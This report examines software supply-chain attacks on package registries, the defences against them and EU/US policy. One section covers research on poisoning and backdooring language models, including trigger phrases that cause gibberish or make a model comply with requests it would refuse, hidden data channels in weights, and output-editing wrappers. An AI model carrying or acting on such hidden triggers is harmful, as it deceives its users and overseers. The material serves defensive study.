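Size alone doesn't protect a model from theft. A data centre may have a connection a hundred times faster, which would cut the transfer from 44 hours to under half an hour. But a company that monitors outgoing traffic could easily notice such a large transfer, and it can also limit how much data its model servers send out. A thief who hid the transfer by using only 1% of the slower connection would need about six months, which would be too long for most criminals, though some spies have stayed in networks for years.

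Access controls are another obstacle. Developers install packages on their laptops, where they rarely need a large model's weights. Malware on a laptop has to find a credential for the storage that holds the weights, and a careful company gives such credentials to very few people. The weights are easier to reach on the servers that answer users' questions, because each server has to load the model. A poisoned package on such a server could read the weights, but it would still have to send them to the attacker.

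*(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack in which a malicious component runs inside the software that trains a model. The component never opens a network connection, because monitoring tools look for unexpected ones. Instead, it hides stolen information in the model, so the information gets out when the company releases the model.

The attacker steals the training settings, such as how quickly the model learns and how many examples it processes at once. Finding good settings can take weeks of computing. The component can record them through tiny adjustments to the model's weights, which the attacker reads after downloading the model. If the company offers the model only as a paid service, the component can train it to answer a few unusual questions with code words for the settings. The researchers recovered the settings without error in all 19 combinations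 of language model and dataset they tested, using models of up to 7 billion parameters.

The recipe hidden in the weights took up only 14 bits because the attacker already had a short list of possible values for each setting. The weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up 112 billion bits. A channel like this can leak a few of a company's choices, but it isn't a practical way to steal the model itself.

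### A secretly changed model

An attacker could alter a model through its training data, the software that trains it, or the files that accompany it when people use it. The attacks in this research usually aim to plant a backdoor, which makes the model behave normally until its input contains a particular trigger, such as a phrase or a mark on a picture.

#### Poisoned training data

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest experiment on poisoned training data. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text to teach each model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

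The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The largest models were trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest, yet they needed no more than 250 poisoned documents. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of the same length, whereas the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training text.

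In two smaller experiments, the attack's success also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. In one, a trigger made a model switch from English to German. In the other, the researchers poisoned the data used to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Fine-tuning is the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. After the poisoning, a trigger made the model comply with requests it would otherwise have refused.

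*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns against drawing broad conclusions from the figure of 250. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the leading models are much larger than 13 billion parameters, so the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model something complicated, such as finding and sending out confidential data. An attacker on the open web also can't be sure that a company will collect the documents or keep them after filtering.

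Attackers might find it more reliable to go through a data supplier. Souly and colleagues note that companies often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. The breach at Mercor shows that hackers can get into such a supplier's systems, although being able to read its files doesn't mean they can change the data it delivers.

#### Does later training remove the backdoor?

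Companies train a model in several stages, so a backdoor planted early has to survive the later ones, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text, their language-switching backdoor slowly weakened.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) planted a backdoor during fine-tuning in models of up to 8 billion parameters. Poisoning about 90 examples, 2% of those that taught the model to refuse, made the trigger work more than 90% of the time. Later clean training, based on people's preferences between answers, deactivated the backdoor.

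By contrast, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) planted backdoors during the first and longest stage of training. The more effective of its two designs survived three later stages of clean training in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Without the trigger, the poisoned models never performed the malicious action on a set of ordinary requests for computer commands, and performed it in at most 0.06% of samples on other prompts.

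Early poisoning may be harder to remove, but these experiments don't show that, because they also differed in their triggers and behaviours. The October study poisoned 0.1% of the training data, which would be a very large amount of data for a leading model. Neither companies nor attackers can therefore be sure whether normal training will remove a backdoor.

#### Malicious training software

Rahaman and colleagues used the same kind of component, an extension to training software, to strengthen a backdoor. Training software accepts extensions from other developers because no single maker can support every type of chip. These extensions handle the model's numbers directly during training, so a malicious extension can change those numbers.

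In the experiment, the attacker tried to make an image classifier put any picture containing a chosen trigger into the wrong category. The attacker added one marked picture to the training data. The extension recognised the mark, showed the picture to the model repeatedly and increased its influence, so that it counted roughly a thousand times. The attack worked between 92.0% and 97.7% of the time across three standard sets of pictures, compared with at most 3.2% for one poisoned picture without the extension. The paper's introduction gives the success rate as over 97% for all three sets, but its results support that only for the simplest one.

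The main test used a small image classifier, so the result may not carry over to large language models. The attacker also needs a lot of access, because the victim must install the malicious extension and train on the marked picture. Anyone who controls the training software could do plenty of damage with simpler methods, but this one leaves few traces.

#### Changing the answers but not the weights

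An attacker may be able to change what users see without altering the model. Most applications put a wrapper around the model, a small program that prepares each question and formats the answer, with a settings file that controls the details. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) altered both the wrapper and its settings file so that neither looked malicious when inspected separately. The wrapper then edited the model's answers before the user saw them.

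The tests covered 15 language and vision models in 75 configurations. On the five models studied most closely, the change appeared in 91 to 100% of outputs without defences and in 68 to 82% with any of four defences. The changes were deliberately harmless, such as an added banner or disclaimer. The models' scores on most standard tests barely changed, so an ordinary quality check could miss the tampering.

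These success rates are not very surprising, because the attack uses a program that can edit the model's answers. Checking only the weights doesn't protect those answers, but the attack fails when a company signs the wrapper and settings along with the model. The attack also needs a secret key on the victim's machine. The published files don't contain that key, so an attacker who could only publish files would need another way to put it there.

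Simpler tampering of this kind has already appeared outside the laboratory. The settings files that sent Claude Code's traffic to unknown services could have let the operators of those services change the replies, although nobody has shown that they did.

#### Why a changed model is hard to detect

A backdoored model gives normal answers to almost every question, so a tester who doesn't know the trigger probably won't notice anything. If the trigger is three words in a fixed order, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possibilities. A tester who tried a million every second would need about four years to go through them all. Getting close to the trigger may not help, since similar phrases rarely set off the backdoor in the language-switching experiment.

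Poisoned training data is also hard to find when there is very little of it. Rahaman and colleagues tested two filters that search a dataset for suspicious pictures. The filters caught 80 to 100% of the poisoned pictures when these made up 5% of the data, but when there was only one, they missed it every time. Five malware scanners did not flag the malicious extension, and a tool for finding backdoors in language models did not flag any of the models with a hidden recipe.

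The researchers chose which tools to test, so other methods might do better. Still, a model with a successful backdoor would look much the same to an outsider as a model without one, so the lack of public cases is weak evidence that nobody has planted one.

### What would a stolen or altered model mean for a military?

There is no public case of a supply-chain attack stealing or altering a model that a military uses. The closest evidence is that UNC6508's targets included military research institutions and that, according to Google, hackers' interest in proprietary AI extends to organisations that use it in the military.

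#### A stolen model

A state that stole a model's weights could run the model on its own computers, where the developer could not see its requests or close its account. It could retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. If an opposing military used the same model, the state could also search in private for inputs that cause errors, such as a pattern that makes the model fail to detect a vehicle. If the stolen version had been trained on classified material, the state might be able to extract some of it.

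A state has easier ways to get a capable model than a supply-chain attack. It can download one whose developer publishes the weights, build its own, or pay for access through a front company. It can also copy some of a commercial model's abilities through distillation. In February 2026, *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI* said that Google had not seen state-backed hackers attack leading models directly, but had often blocked attempts by private companies to copy a model through queries. Google's September report describes spies targeting proprietary AI research, so the February finding may already be out of date.

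This is a good argument about general ability. If the best free model is six months behind the best secret one, stolen weights give a state a lead of about six months, and only if it has enough chips to run the model. The argument is weaker when the thief wants to study one particular model. A distilled copy may be good at the same tasks but fail on different inputs, so it is a less reliable guide to the original's weaknesses. Free models also don't replace a military's own specialised version.

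#### An altered model

The argument also doesn't apply to sabotage, because there is no legitimate way to put a backdoor in an opponent's model. Sabotage also doesn't require moving terabytes out of a guarded network. The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment would take up about two megabytes, compared with 26 gigabytes for the weights of the largest model they poisoned.

Even a simple backdoor could matter in a war. If a model produced gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared, the enemy could stop it from summarising intercepted messages by putting the phrase in them. This could work even on a network with no internet connection, because analysts would load the messages themselves. An image classifier with a backdoor might mislabel any vehicle that carried a particular mark.

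The attacker would have to guess years in advance which model a military would choose, or poison a popular one and hope the military picked it. The military might retrain the model, which could remove the backdoor, or have people check its conclusions. Using the trigger could also reveal the backdoor, so a state might save the backdoor for a crisis without knowing whether it still worked.

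## Which technical defences work, and which have attackers passed?

Waiting a few days before installing a new version of a package is one of the simplest and most effective defences. In most of the large package attacks of 2025 and 2026, registries removed the malicious versions within hours, so anyone who waited a few days never received them. Attackers have got past more elaborate defences, including two-factor login, approval by a second engineer and signed records of how a package was built.

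Some defences make it harder to publish a malicious version under a trusted name. Others limit how many machines it reaches once it is published, or leave less on each machine for it to steal.

### Protecting the right to publish

PyPI has required two-factor login for publishing since the start of 2024. This stops a thief who has only a password, but the maintainer of debug and chalk lost his account to a fake email about two-factor login. A fake website can collect a six-digit code as easily as a password, then pass both to the real site. A hardware key protects much better against this because it responds only to the real site's address. PyPI recommends using one, and advises maintainers to use two-factor login on their email and code-hosting accounts too.

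In June 2026 npm added a delay for accounts that control important packages. GitHub, which owns npm, says these accounts become read-only for 72 hours after someone changes the email address or uses a recovery code, which gives the real owner time to notice a takeover. The delay might not have stopped the axios attackers, because they controlled the maintainer's own computer and could use the access it already had.

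#### Tokens that expire

A thief can use a permanent token months after stealing it, and npm has spent a year getting rid of such tokens. On 5 November 2025, GitHub's *npm security update* (2025) announced that users could no longer create npm's "classic" tokens and that newer tokens with publishing rights would last at most 90 days. A month later, npm revoked the remaining classic tokens. A maintainer who logs in from the command line now gets a two-hour session, according to GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025).

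Some tokens still skip two-factor login so that build pipelines can publish without a person present. A thief with such a token used to be able to add a maintainer or create more tokens as well, and so keep access after the owner revoked the first. GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) says these changes now require a person to complete a two-factor login. But a worm needs only the right to publish, which GitHub expects these tokens to keep until around January 2027 (*npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation*, 2026).

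Trusted publishing is meant to replace the permanent tokens that projects store for publishing packages. The registry records which build pipeline may publish a package, and when the pipeline runs, it proves its identity and receives a short-lived token. npm, PyPI and the main registries for Ruby, Rust and .NET packages support this, and LiteLLM and telnyx adopted it after the attacks in March.

Trusted publishing on npm had a serious flaw. npm identified an approved pipeline by its GitHub repository's name rather than the repository's permanent ID. Names can change hands, so a stranger who obtained an abandoned one could presumably have published the package. Adebayo (2026) reports in *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* that the security company Bloom found more than 1,500 vulnerable packages. Their combined all-time downloads were a little over 10 million,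 fewer than axios gets in a day. GitHub fixed the flaw on 2 October, almost four months after Bloom reported it.

#### Approval by a person

Since May 2026, npm maintainers have been able to turn on staged publishing. A new version then waits at the registry until a maintainer approves it with a two-factor login, so an attacker can't release anything using only a token stolen from a build pipeline. This should be very effective against worms, which depend on publishing without a person's help. However, it is optional, and it adds a step to every release.

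Requiring approval protects a project only if an attacker can't give that approval. The attacker who compromised LiteLLM in October got past a two-person rule with two stolen tokens. npm's system would have been harder to defeat this way because it requires a two-factor login as well as a token.

### Isolated builds

The May 2026 attack on TanStack showed that attackers can also steal a short-lived token while it still works. According to traeai's *Postmortem*, a summary of TanStack's own account, they took a temporary npm token from the release process as it ran and stole none from storage. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that they published 84 malicious versions in six minutes.

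According to SLSA (2026), the attackers first proposed a change to TanStack's code from an outside account, as anyone can do with an open-source project. One of TanStack's automated checks ran code from the proposal with the project's own permissions. That code put tampered files in a cache, a store of downloaded packages that several processes share to save time. When the release process later used the cache, it ran the tampered files, which took its publishing token.

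An isolated build keeps each run separate, so one run can't change files that another will use. It also stops the code inside a run from reaching the keys that sign the finished package. The SLSA standard requires this isolation at its third build level.

In June 2026, GitHub made two changes that address the same weaknesses. Its standard tool for fetching code now refuses, by default, to load an outsider's code in the situations attackers most often exploit. Runs that outsiders can trigger can still read the shared cache but can no longer change it. Together, these changes would probably have stopped the TanStack attack, but in August the attackers behind the ChainDrop worm still published through keyv's automated release process.

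### What a provenance attestation proves

A provenance attestation is a signed record of which source code and build pipeline produced a package. Before installing the package, a developer's tools can check that the record matches the expected project and pipeline. An attacker who steals a token and uploads a malicious version from their own computer can't produce such a record.

AutoDoc Security Notes, a personal blog, points out that the malicious axios versions had no attestation because the attackers published them by hand, whereas legitimate releases came from a verified pipeline. Microsoft noticed a similar break in the pattern at Mastra. GitHub says that security researchers now investigate when a package suddenly stops using trusted publishing. But a missing attestation protects only people whose tools reject packages without one, and npm continued to distribute the malicious axios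 versions for about three hours.

All 84 malicious TanStack versions had valid attestations, which correctly named TanStack's repository, release process and main branch. A tool that compared these details with the expected values would have accepted every version, because the packages had come from TanStack's pipeline. The attestations did not record that the attackers' code was also running in that pipeline.

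Several reports said that the packages met SLSA's third level, which made the standard look worthless. SLSA replies that npm's built-in attestations meet only the second level, which doesn't require isolated builds. SLSA has an interest in defending its standard, but the third level does explicitly forbid one build from tampering with another's cache. GitHub's current method for reaching the third level requires a project to use a shared release process, so everyone has to trust whoever controls that process.

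SLSA thinks a simpler check, an alert about packages published during failed runs, would have revealed the attack within minutes. Both runs that published malicious TanStack versions failed because an automated test found a problem, but by then the attackers had already used the stolen token to publish the packages.

A more thorough check is to have someone else rebuild the package from the public source code on separate machines. If the rebuilt copy differs from the published one, someone may have tampered with the original build. This works only for packages whose builds produce identical files each time, and it doesn't reveal malicious code already in the source.

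### Fixed versions

A lock file limits a project's exposure to new malicious versions. PyPI says it should contain a checksum for each package as well as a version number. A checksum is a short fingerprint calculated from the package's contents, so if anyone changes the contents, the checksum no longer matches and the installation fails.

The attack on Trivy shows why a version number alone doesn't protect a build pipeline. Many pipelines run Trivy through an add-on that they select by a label such as "version 0.34". Aqua's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) reports that the attackers moved 76 of the add-on's 77 labels to malicious code. Pipelines that had used the same version for years started running the attackers' code without any visible change, but those that had recorded the fingerprint of a safe version did not.

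PyPI has closed a similar gap. Willison (2026) reports that it now rejects new files for any release more than 14 days old. Maintainers could previously add files to a release years after publishing it, so someone who stole a maintainer's token could have added malware to an old version that many projects trusted.

Fixed versions also help protect coding agents' add-ons. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* describes a January 2026 demonstration in which a harmless skill depended on a package without specifying its version. The attacker could publish a malicious version later, and the skill would fetch it the next time it ran. No review of the skill at installation could have found the malware, because it did not exist yet.

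However, the developer eventually has to update the lock file, and may do so in the few hours when a malicious version is available.

### Blocked install scripts

Many packages include scripts that run during installation, for example to prepare the package for a particular type of computer. The axios and Mastra malware used such scripts. Since npm version 12, released in July 2026, these scripts run only if the developer approves them. By default, version 12 also blocks dependencies from outside the registry.

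npm was late to make this change. pnpm, another program for installing the same packages, blocked the scripts in January 2025, according to blog.stephane-robert.info.

Blocking install scripts denies attackers their fastest method, but malware can also run in website visitors' browsers, as with debug and chalk, or during compilation, as with the Rust packages. Some legitimate packages also need their install scripts to work, so developers will have to approve a few. Developers who see these requests often may start approving them without looking.

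### A seven-day wait

With a waiting period, the installer ignores any version less than, say, seven days old. The malicious LiteLLM versions of March 2026 were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes. An installer with a seven-day wait would have ignored them until 31 March, more than 165 hours after PyPI removed them. In the formula for reach, the share of developers with this wait who fetch the malicious version while it is live falls to zero.

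PyPI counted about 119,000 downloads of those versions. If half of the installations had used a waiting period and PyPI had reacted just as quickly, there would have been about 60,000 downloads, and none if all of them had used one. A one-day wait would have been enough, and would also have been long enough to avoid the malicious versions of telnyx, axios, debug and chalk.

The security engineer William Woodruff argued for waiting periods in November 2025, and Willison endorsed the idea in *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*. Of the ten supply-chain attacks Woodruff examined, eight lasted less than a week. A week's wait would not have stopped the XZ Utils backdoor, which went unnoticed for about five weeks, or the malware in typo-crypto, which lasted a year. Waiting therefore protects much better against thieves who act quickly than against spies who are patient.

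Few projects used waiting periods in early 2026. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined Dependabot, a GitHub tool that proposes updates to a project's dependencies. GitHub added an optional waiting period to the tool in July 2025. Ten months later, only 135 (about 9%) of 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot had tried it. Most of those that set a general delay chose seven days. One project misspelled the setting, so its waiting period had no effect.

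Waiting has since become much more common because more tools do it by default. In April 2026, pnpm began ignoring versions less than 24 hours old, and in July Dependabot began waiting three days before proposing an update. npm has offered a waiting period since February, but developers have to turn it on. The code editor VS Code delays automatic updates of its extensions by only two hours, which would have been too short to stop any of the attacks above.

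#### Does waiting delay security fixes?

Waiting a week to install a new version can leave a developer exposed for a week longer if that version fixes a flaw criminals are already exploiting. Dependabot and Renovate, a similar tool, therefore skip the waiting period by default when an update fixes a known vulnerability. npm warns developers when its own waiting period blocks a security fix, and lets them exempt particular packages.

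These exceptions apply only if someone has announced the vulnerability. If a maintainer fixes a flaw without mentioning it, the fix is delayed like any other update. For most updates, a delay of a few days makes little difference, since many projects already leave known flaws unfixed for years. Datadog notes that waiting also doesn't protect against accidental flaws in versions that are already old enough to install.

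#### Must somebody install first?

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that people who wait rely on others to get hacked first and raise the alarm. It argues that if everyone waited, the malware would still be there when the waiting period ended.

The objection is correct if victims are the only people who find malware. Suppose again that each environment running the malicious code has a 1 in 10,000 chance per hour of noticing and reporting it, and that 2,000 environments would run it if nobody waited. For simplicity, the number of environments in the table stays the same throughout the week.

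| Share who wait | Environments running the code | Average time to first report | Chance of no report in seven days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 5 hours | Almost zero |
| 90% | 200 | 50 hours | 3% |
| 99% | 20 | 3 weeks | 71% |

A seven-day wait would still work well if 90% of users adopted it, but if 99% did, the wait would usually end before anyone noticed the attack.

Automated scanners examine new packages whether or not anyone installs them. GitHub says npm scans every version and finds malicious code in hundreds of newly published packages a day. By late 2025, AWS had contributed reports on more than 40,000 malicious npm packages to a public database. Security companies' scanners flagged the malicious versions of the debug and chalk packages within minutes.

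These totals don't settle the question, because most malware on PyPI, and probably on npm, arrives in completely new packages. Malware hidden in an established package may be harder to find. The warnings PyPI received about LiteLLM came from users, including an engineer at FutureSearch whose computer was infected. Victims still find some attacks that scanners miss, so scanners would need to improve if everyone waited.

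### How reliable are the scanners?

A scanner has to find malicious packages without blocking too many harmless ones. More than 30,000 packages appear on npm every day, so a false-alarm rate of 1% would wrongly flag about 300 of them. A person at npm therefore confirms each detection before the registry acts, which slows removal.

Jandali, Sheybani and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce both kinds of error with *Preflight*, which tests a package the way a particular program uses it. Preflight first lists the package's functions that the program refers to, without using AI. An AI model then writes short tests that call those functions. Preflight runs the tests in a sealed environment, records which files, programs and network addresses the package uses, and compares the results with those from an earlier version of the package.

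Preflight flagged four of five test cases from real attacks and none of 100 harmless packages. In the fifth case, the program used LiteLLM without calling the infected part, so Preflight reported it as clean. That verdict was correct for the program, but the infected package would have remained on the machine, where another program could have called the infected part.

One of the four detections, of a package called DurableTask, relied partly on false signs. Preflight labels a package "malicious" if it finds at least two serious signs, and it counted three suspicious network addresses for DurableTask. Two of those addresses belonged to the test environment. With only one real sign, Preflight would have rated the package "suspicious" under its rules.

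The absence of false alarms is encouraging, but 100 packages is a small sample. If the true false-alarm rate were 3%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 100 tests. At a 3% rate, a team that updates 20 packages a week would get a false alarm roughly every two weeks, which might be tolerable, but a registry the size of npm would get 900 a day.

The most useful result may come from two of the attacks, involving Ultralytics and a package called ctx. The researchers saw nothing wrong when they only loaded each package, but found malicious behaviour in both when they called the functions that a real program would use. A scanner that only installs and loads a package would have missed these attacks, and blocking install scripts wouldn't have stopped them.

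*Autonomous OSS Threat Detection via Taxonomy-Aligned LLMs* (Niloy, 2026) reports that GPT-4 sorted written descriptions of 999 known attacks into five types, such as look-alike names and compromised build pipelines, with 97.0% accuracy. This isn't a detection rate. The study included no harmless packages, so it can't show how often the model would miss an attack or raise a false alarm. Sorting reports could still help a security team decide how to respond.

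Niloy credits the result to the prompt, which defined each type of attack, rather than to the size of the model. But he says a much smaller model received the same prompt and got only 65.7% right, so the choice of model seems to have mattered a great deal.

Attackers also study how scanners work. AWS has seen them split malicious code among several packages that each look harmless alone, or keep it on a server and activate it long after the package is published. Other malware checks whether it is running on a real developer's machine and does nothing if it detects signs of a test environment. Some malware is written to mislead AI scanners. These methods make a clean scan weaker evidence than a detection.

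PyPI now rejects compressed package archives that different programs would unpack differently. With such an archive, an attacker could get a scanner to inspect one set of files while the installer used another. PyPI found no evidence that anyone had exploited such archives there.

### Giving malware less to steal

Even if malware runs, it can steal only what it can reach. A coding agent usually has all of its developer's access, although most tasks need very little of it. The developer can instead run the agent in a separate environment with one project, no personal files, and a token that expires the same day and can change only that project. A credential stealer there would find that token instead of the developer's cloud keys, server logins and cryptocurrency wallets.

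Asking the developer to approve every installation is less practical. Adebayo reports Bloom's estimate that AI agents install nearly 350 packages a month on some developers' machines, or about 12 a day, not counting their dependencies. Few people would examine each one carefully. Automatic limits, such as a separate environment and a waiting period, don't depend on the developer's attention.

The best evidence that separation works comes from companies' build systems, not from coding agents. Aqua keeps its commercial products separate from open-source Trivy, with different pipelines, credentials and signing systems. It also adopts new open-source code only after a delay and a security review. Aqua found no sign that the March attack affected its commercial products, even though the attackers took control of the open-source releases and later published some of its internal code.

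Monitoring where a build pipeline sends data also helps. A credential stealer has to send out what it finds, usually to an address the pipeline has never contacted. GitHub is testing a feature that records all outgoing connections from its pipelines and plans to let customers block unexpected ones. Monitoring would be less useful on a developer's laptop, which contacts new addresses all day.

### Replacing credentials after an attack

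After an infection, a company should assume that the attacker has every credential the malware could read. Grafana Labs, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, discovered in May 2026 that replacing most of those credentials isn't enough.

The malware from the TanStack attack ran in Grafana Labs' build systems on the evening of 11 May. The company replaced the credentials it believed had leaked but missed one, according to its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026). An attacker began using that credential on the morning of 14 May and was copying the company's code by the afternoon. Grafana Labs received a ransom demand the next day, which it refused to pay.

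Grafana Labs confirmed the break-in on 16 May and suspended all its GitHub applications within four hours. It needed another day to find and replace the last credentials the attacker might have reached. Engineers then checked 1,200 repositories for tampering, carried out thousands of reviews, and found that the attacker had not reached customers' systems. The company says its code was copied but not altered, although its timeline includes malicious changes that engineers reversed on 17 May. It presumably means the code that customers use, in which an outside investigation also found no tampering.

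It is safer to revoke all the old credentials together before creating new ones, even if some services stop working in between, because an attacker who still holds a working credential may use it to steal the new ones. This may have happened at Trivy. The new credentials should also be created on a clean machine, since malware on an infected one could steal them immediately.

Revoking credentials while malware is still running can be a mistake, because some malware, like the Tensorlake worm, can respond by destroying files. A company can reduce this risk by disconnecting infected machines first. That takes only minutes, but the company has to know which machines are infected, and the attacker can keep using the credentials while it searches for them.

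To speed up revocation, GitHub has since June 2026 let business customers cancel all of one user's credentials at once, without first having to list them all. This covers only access to GitHub, and the user's laptop may also hold keys for cloud services, databases and AI providers. Short-lived credentials reduce the work further because they expire even if nobody revokes them. After freezing most changes to its code on 18 May, Grafana Labs reopened each repository only once engineers had reviewed it and switched it to short-lived credentials with narrow permissions.

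## What can governments and large companies do about the threat?

A secure package benefits everyone who uses it, but its maintainers do most of the work of securing it, often without pay. According to *EU CRA and the Open Source Ecosystem*, most commercial products consist mainly of open-source code, so their makers depend on people they don't employ. AWS thinks the XZ Utils attacker exploited volunteer maintainers' limited time.

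Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2,000 companies use a package and that each year there is a 1% chance of an attack that would cost each of them $10,000. Preventing the attack would save the companies an average of $200,000 a year in total. If the precautions take $5,000 worth of the maintainer's time, they are an excellent investment for the group. But the maintainer gets almost none of the benefit, and each company saves only $100 a year, so no company has a reason to pay the $5,000 alone, and each would do best if the others paid.

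Companies can solve this by paying jointly, or governments can make the companies that profit from a package responsible for its security.

### Paying for security

On 17 March 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that supports many open-source projects, announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. The money is meant to help maintainers deal with a large volume of vulnerability reports, many produced by AI. AWS gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software.

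Two days after the announcement, TeamPCP used stolen access to publish a malicious version of Trivy. Fixing accidental flaws would not have stopped that attack, so the grants address a related problem more than they address deliberate supply chain attacks.

The $12.5 million is also small for the task. One of the programmes managing it aims to help "hundreds of thousands of projects". Split equally among 200,000 projects, the money comes to $62.50 each. Split among only the 730 PyPI packages that Tsakpinis and colleagues found most important, it comes to about $17,000 each, which might pay for a security review but not for a permanent second maintainer. The lowest police estimate of the cleanup costs from TeamPCP's attacks is 16 times the full $12.5 million.

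A larger pledge came in 2022, when a plan to secure open-source software attracted more than $30 million at its launch, according to OpenSSF's *10-Point Open Source and Software Supply Chain Security Mobilization Plan Released*. The plan's backers thought the work would need about $150 million over two years.

Funding helps more packages when it improves a registry. AWS says that Alpha-Omega, one of the two programmes managing the new grants, has already helped the Rust Foundation introduce trusted publishing. Any maintainer on Rust's registry can now use it, however small the package.

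#### Akrites

In June 2026, about 20 organisations launched Akrites, an effort to fix flaws in important open-source software before attackers can use them. The members include AWS, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several banks and telecoms companies. They promised engineers as well as money, but the Linux Foundation's announcement gives no total.

Akrites has a shared team that checks vulnerability reports, works on fixes with maintainers and keeps the flaws secret in the meantime. This should spare maintainers from receiving the same report from several companies. Endor Labs, a member of Akrites, says maintainers have patched fewer than 5% of the thousands of confirmed flaws found in recent months.

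Akrites could also help against hijacked packages, though that is not its main purpose. If an important package has no active maintainer, Akrites will act as "maintainer of last resort", which would leave fewer abandoned projects for attackers to take over. But its team would be an attractive target, because it could publish many packages and would hold details of unfixed flaws.

When the March grants were announced, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, said that grant funding alone would not solve the problems AI tools are causing for open-source security teams. Voluntary funding also only partly solves the incentive problem, because companies that contribute nothing still get the fixes.

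### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) makes companies responsible for the security of the software and connected devices they sell in the EU, including any open-source components. Companies have had to report serious incidents since 11 September 2026, and most of the Act's other duties start on 11 December 2027.

A company must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a severe incident, a fuller report within 72 hours and a final report within a month after that. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The company must also inform affected users. Severe incidents include anything that puts malicious code into a product or its users' systems, so a poisoned update counts as one.

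The 24-hour deadline is too late to stop people from installing most malicious packages. PyPI, for example, removed the poisoned LiteLLM versions in under three hours. But a warning can still prevent the next attack. Five days passed between the malicious Trivy release and the LiteLLM attack, so a prompt warning could have given LiteLLM up to four days to replace its publishing token.

From December 2027, companies will have to check the outside components they use. The Act suggests checking whether a component gets regular security updates, has known vulnerabilities and passes extra security tests. The first two checks would not have revealed that an attacker was about to take over the axios maintainer's computer. A company could do both and still install the malicious version the next day, unless it also waited before installing new versions.

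A company that finds a vulnerability in an open-source component must also report it to the maintainer and share any fix it writes. This duty addresses the incentive problem more directly because it moves some of the repair work from volunteers to companies that earn money from the package.

Many companies may not be ready for the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA). Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) cites a survey by OpenSSF and Linux Foundation Research in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the Act.

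#### Could the law drive volunteers away?

TechRadar's *Open source foundations unite on common standards for EU’s Cyber Resilience Act* reports that critics of the Act's first draft warned it could deter developers from releasing their work. A volunteer has little reason to keep publishing a package if a mistake could lead to a large fine. Companies would then lose the package or continue using an old version that nobody maintains.

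The final law addresses this by assigning duties according to who makes money from the software. It also creates a category called open-source stewards for organisations, such as foundations, that provide lasting support for software meant for commercial use but don't sell it.

| Who | Duties under the Act | Fines possible? |
|---|---|---|
| A company that sells software | Secure design, component checks, security updates and incident reports | Yes |
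| An open-source steward | A security policy, cooperation with authorities and some incident reports | No |
| A volunteer who earns nothing from the package | None | No |
| A registry that only hosts packages | None as a distributor | No |

Aertsen's *Tracking CRA implementation for Free and Open Source Software and its Stewards* credits pressure from open-source developers with helping to correct the draft law's unintended effects. In July 2026, the European Commission published guidance on interpreting the law. According to Open Source For You, the guidance distinguishes voluntary donations from payments users must make to get the software or its essential updates. The guidance isn't binding, but Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) expects national authorities to use it to interpret the rules consistently.

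The law works well for volunteers who want no income from their work, but less well for maintainers who want to make a living from a package. Charging for technical support can count as commercial activity if the fees do more than cover costs, and the maintainer may then have the duties of a manufacturer. Sponsorship is legally safer, but it depends on companies paying for software they can get free.

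The Act's exemptions also leave gaps. Hosting packages does not by itself give npm or PyPI any duties, even though their rules affect every user. The Act excludes products made exclusively for defence and only encourages governments to protect them at least as well as the products it covers.

### US rules and guidance

The United States has relied more on its power as a customer. After the SolarWinds attack, a 2021 presidential order led federal agencies to require software suppliers to sign a form stating that they followed certain secure development practices. In January 2026, the White House budget office withdrew this government-wide requirement and let each agency decide what assurance it needs from suppliers.

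Agencies now have more freedom to ask for useful evidence, such as records of how a supplier protects its build pipeline. But a supplier may face different demands from each agency, and an agency with few security experts may ask for very little. The old form was also weak, because suppliers mostly vouched for themselves.

Governments have issued more guidance than law on AI. The National Security Agency and its partners published advice on protecting AI data in May 2025. A defence law signed that December required the Pentagon to develop security requirements for the AI it buys, covering risks such as poisoned data and theft.

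Sherman (2025), in *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, argues that ordinary security standards already address many of the risks to AI data. Limiting access and encrypting files, for example, protect model weights much as they protect other secrets. But he says new defences are needed against poisoned training data, which can be present even in an encrypted file, and against hidden backdoors.

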